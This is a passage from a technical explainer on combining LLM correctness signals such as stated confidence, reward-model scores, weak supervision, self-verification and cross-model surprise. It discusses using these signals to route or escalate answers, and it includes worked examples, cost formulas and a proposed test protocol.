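How much combining signals appears to help depends on the baseline. Adding verbal uncertainty to semantic entropy raised Qwen's AUROC by 0.22, but verbal uncertainty alone did slightly better than the combination. Across all nine model-dataset pairs, the average gain over the better single signal was about 0.018. A combination that includes a reward score should also be compared with the better single signal. If adding a reward score to stated confidence raises AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80, but the reward score alone also reaches 0.80, the operator can drop the stated confidence.

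### Weak supervision

An operator may have several reward models and judges but too few labels to fit a weight for each. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a method for this case. Weaver turns each scorer's output into a vote of correct or incorrect, then combines the votes with different weights using weak supervision, a set of statistical techniques that infer labels from many unreliable sources. The paper's motivation is that judges and reward models too often accept wrong answers.

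A simple version of weak supervision shows how agreement can reveal accuracy without an answer key. Suppose three scorers have accuracies $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the same for correct and incorrect answers, and make independent errors. Let $c_{ij}$ be how often scorers $i$ and $j$ agree minus how often they disagree. Then

$$c_{ij}=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1),\qquad (2a_1-1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

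If scorers 1 and 2 agree on 62% of answers, 1 and 3 on 56%, and 2 and 3 on 54%, the values of $c$ are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The formula gives $(2a_1-1)^2=0.36$, so $a_1=0.8$ if the scorer is better than chance. The same calculation gives 0.7 and 0.6 for scorers 2 and 3. Weighting each vote by $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ then gives the three scorers weights of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41.

The method estimates accuracy from agreement, so it gives too much weight to scorers that share errors, such as two reward models that both prefer long answers. Binary votes also lose information, because a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. A scalar reward model needs a cut-off before it can vote, and if its scores are offset between prompts, the same cut-off can produce wrong votes. An operator could include stated confidence as another voter, but should then test the result on some labelled answers, because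 agreement can't reveal an error that all the scorers share.

### Self-verification

A cheap source of a second opinion is the policy itself. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had models choose an answer from a list and then measured P(True) for that answer. He compared it with two scores based on the token probabilities of the listed options, one averaged over tokens and one summed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROCs were:

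| Benchmark | Average likelihood | Summed likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, difficult science questions | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |

On TruthfulQA, P(True) did better than the average likelihood but worse than the summed likelihood, which needs no second prompt. The summed likelihood was also used to select the answers it scored, so the two methods weren't compared on strictly the same answers. P(True) did worse with other models. With TinyLlama-1.1B, its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.363, so it tended to give higher scores to wrong answers than to correct ones.

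One explanation is that a model can detect an error in its reasoning but not a misconception it has learned. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. He didn't combine the signals, so P(True) might have added useful information to the summed likelihood even where it was the weaker signal. A reward model trained on human preferences could reproduce the same popular misconceptions as the policy, so a dataset like TruthfulQA is good for checking whether they share errors before combining their signals.

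### Cross-model disagreement

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second language model that reads the first model's answer. They measured how surprising the second model found the $T$ tokens of the answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_2(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $p_2$ is the second model's probability for each token. If the answer is a single token and the second model assigns it a probability of 0.02, the value is 50, which suggests an error. Like a reward model, the second model processes the answer once without generating any text, but it needs no training for the task.

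On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this measure had a mean AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own uncertainty. Some of the best results came from pairs of similar size but different families. When Qwen-7B read answers by OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.503 for OLMo's own uncertainty. The measure did much worse on TriviaQA with supporting text when Qwen-7B read answers by Mistral-7B, a model about as accurate as Qwen-7B. Its AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana suggest that surprise stops being informative when the two models have the same gaps in knowledge.

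How the second model was used also mattered. On MMLU, for model pairs that differed by more than five points in accuracy, surprise had a mean AUROC of 0.749, while asking the second model whether the answer was correct gave 0.518, almost chance. On GSM8K's word problems, having the second model write its own solution and comparing final answers did far better than either method, at 0.898, but took much more computation.

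A reward model built on a different model family from the policy may therefore combine better with stated confidence than one built on the same family. But Malik and colleagues found that using a different base model from the policy's is a drawback when the reward model is used for training, so an operator may need one reward model to train the policy and another to check its answers.

### Acting on disagreement

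Instead of calculating a combined probability, a system can release an answer when both signals pass a threshold, send it to a stronger model or a person when they disagree, and withhold it when both fail. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and each signal passes 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If the signals are independent given correctness, the groups are:

| Result | Answers | Share correct |
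|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 448 | 86% |
| One passes | 384 | 50% |
| Neither passes | 168 | 14% |

Using one signal alone would release 640 answers, 75% of them correct. But suppose both signals pass the same 160 wrong answers and are independent only on the correct ones. Requiring answers to pass both signals would then release 544 answers, only 71% of them correct. All 192 answers in the disagreement group would be correct, so reviewing them would catch no errors. An operator can check for shared errors by labelling a random sample from each group, including the one where both signals pass.

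*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routing, which chooses a model for each question, from cascading, which tries a small model first and moves to a larger one if the answer looks poor. A reward model needs an answer to score, so it fits naturally into a cascade. The survey also describes BEST-Route, which estimates from the question which model to use and how many answers to sample, then has a reward model pick the best answer. Offsets between prompts don't matter in this use because the reward model only compares answers to the same question.

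### Whether escalation helps

Escalating a problem to a stronger model helps only if that model succeeds where the weaker one failed. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested Google's Gemma-3 1B and 12B on 250 GSM8K problems. They sampled ten answers per problem from the small model and calculated the entropy across groups of matching answers. This entropy detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871, but the AUROC was 0.734 for detecting problems that the small model got wrong and the large one got right. The small model is also uncertain about very hard problems, and escalating those doesn't help if the large model fails too.

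For the same reason, they recommend calculating what a perfect escalation rule could achieve before testing any signal. On GSM8K, the small model was right 37.2% of the time and the large one 48.4%, while a perfect rule would have reached 57.2%. Escalating 56% of problems by entropy gave 52.8% accuracy, and escalating the same number at random gave 43.5%. On a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, a perfect rule would have gained only two points over always using the large model, so no signal could have shown much benefit. In a small preliminary sample from PopQA, the large model answered only 28% correctly and the small model was never right where the large one was wrong, so looking up the facts would have helped more than escalating.

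A perfect escalation rule would outperform always using the large model only on problems that the small model gets right and the large model gets wrong. A reward model could help on these problems by scoring both answers after escalation, with the higher-scoring one kept. Pishehvar and colleagues didn't test this.

### Comparison with question difficulty

A signal may predict mistakes only because it recognises hard questions. In the arithmetic problems, difficulty was the number of digits times the number of operations, which a short program could read from the question. Pishehvar and colleagues used this number as a score and compared it with entropy on 96 problems, in two runs with fresh samples:

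| Score | First run, AUROC | Second run, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of ten samples | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Difficulty read from the question | 0.839 | 0.830 |

Entropy's AUROC differed by 0.037 between the two runs, which used the same problems and models, so the researchers treat gaps below about 0.04 as noise. By that standard, entropy computed from ten samples per problem was no better than counting digits and operations. On GSM8K, entropy had a clear lead, with an AUROC of 0.871 against 0.649 for difficulty, and the lead held on another 150 problems (0.863 against 0.621).

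The GSM8K comparison is a weaker test than it looks. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, which no system has when it answers. They call this an upper bound on what difficulty could contribute, but line count is a crude measure, and a classifier that reads the question might do better. A question-only probe trained by Phillips and colleagues beat semantic entropy for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA. An operator should therefore train a similar question-only probe and check whether the reward score improves on it.

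A method that retrieves similar past questions had the same problem. Its AUROC for predicting whether the large model would succeed was 0.908 on arithmetic but 0.518 on GSM8K. The researchers had expected the drop because, in the arithmetic set, questions that the retrieval system matched as similar were almost always equally difficult.

They also tested a combination of entropy and token probability. On arithmetic, token probability ranked answers slightly worse than chance, and adding it to entropy lowered the AUROC for detecting the small model's mistakes from 0.830 to 0.752 in one run and from 0.867 to 0.759 in the other. On GSM8K, adding it changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. The combination had reached an AUROC of 1.000 in a pilot with 15 problems, which is a reason not to judge a method of combining signals on a handful of mistakes.

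### The cost of a second signal

A signal can rank answers well and still cost more than it saves. If one answer from the small model costs 1, an answer from the large model costs $\gamma$, the system draws $k$ samples and escalates a share $r$ of questions, the average cost is

$$k+r\gamma$$

With $k=10$, $r=0.56$ and $\gamma=12$, roughly the ratio of the models' sizes, the cascade's relative compute is 16.7, which is more than using the large model for every question. With five samples, the combination of entropy and token probability reached 50.8% accuracy at a relative compute of 9.8, so it was more accurate than the large model alone and used less compute.

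A reward model can score a single answer, which avoids repeated sampling. If scoring an answer costs $c_{\text{rew}}$, a cascade that uses one answer, its stated confidence and its reward score costs about $1+c_{\text{rew}}+r\gamma$, where $r$ is the share of questions escalated and $\gamma$ is the cost of the large model. At equal accuracy, adding the reward score saves money if it reduces $r$ by more than $c_{\text{rew}}/\gamma$. If scoring costs 0.5 and the large model costs 12, $r$ must fall by more than 4.2 percentage points.

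### A test protocol

Suppose a company releases a policy's answer if the answer's estimated probability of being correct is high enough, and otherwise sends the question to a stronger model. The company already uses the policy's stated confidence to estimate this probability and wants to know whether to add a reward model.

1. Collect 1,000 recent questions and have the policy answer each one with a single, fixed confidence prompt. The wording matters, because Meyer and colleagues found that equivalent prompts moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Label the answers, run the stronger model on the same questions and label its answers too.
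2. Set aside 600 questions for the final test. On the other 400, check how well the reward score ranks answers that have nearly the same stated confidence, and measure how often both signals are high for wrong answers.
3. Train a classifier to predict correctness from the question alone. Use cross-fitting to get its predictions for the 400 questions.
4. Fit three logistic regressions on the 400 questions. One uses the question-only estimate and the length of the answer. Another adds stated confidence, and the last adds the reward score as well.
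5. Choose a release threshold for each regression on the 400 questions, then freeze everything. On the 600 test questions, compare the Brier scores, the share of questions escalated and the accuracy of the whole system, including the stronger model's answers.

To see how the reward score enters a decision, hold the question-only estimate and the length fixed, and suppose the last regression reduces to

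$$p=\sigma\!\left(-1.1+0.5\log\frac{c}{1-c}+0.6\,s\right)$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $s$ the reward score. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a probability of 0.77 if its reward score is 2 and 0.50 if it is 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would release the answer in the first case and escalate in the second. A confidence of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so the company should limit stated values to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 before fitting.

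Suppose adding the reward score reduces the share of test questions the system escalates from 40% to 34% at the same overall accuracy. With the costs above, this saves 0.06 × 12 = 0.72 units per question, or 0.22 after subtracting the scoring cost of 0.5. The company should then resample the test questions to estimate the uncertainty in the reduction. If the reduction could plausibly be between 1 and 11 points, the net result ranges from a loss of 0.38 to a gain of 0.82 units per question, and the company needs more labelled questions before it decides whether to use the score.

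If the reward score does help, the company can test why by sampling several answers to each question and replacing each answer's reward score with the average score of the other answers to that question. If the regression works equally well with these averages, the reward score mostly reflects how easy the question is, and a better question-only classifier might work as well at lower cost. If the benefit disappears, the reward score is capturing differences between answers to the same question.

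The company can lower the cost further by scoring only answers whose release depends on the reward score. If those are half of all answers, the average scoring cost falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the savings cover the cost of the reward model once it reduces escalations by 2.1 percentage points.
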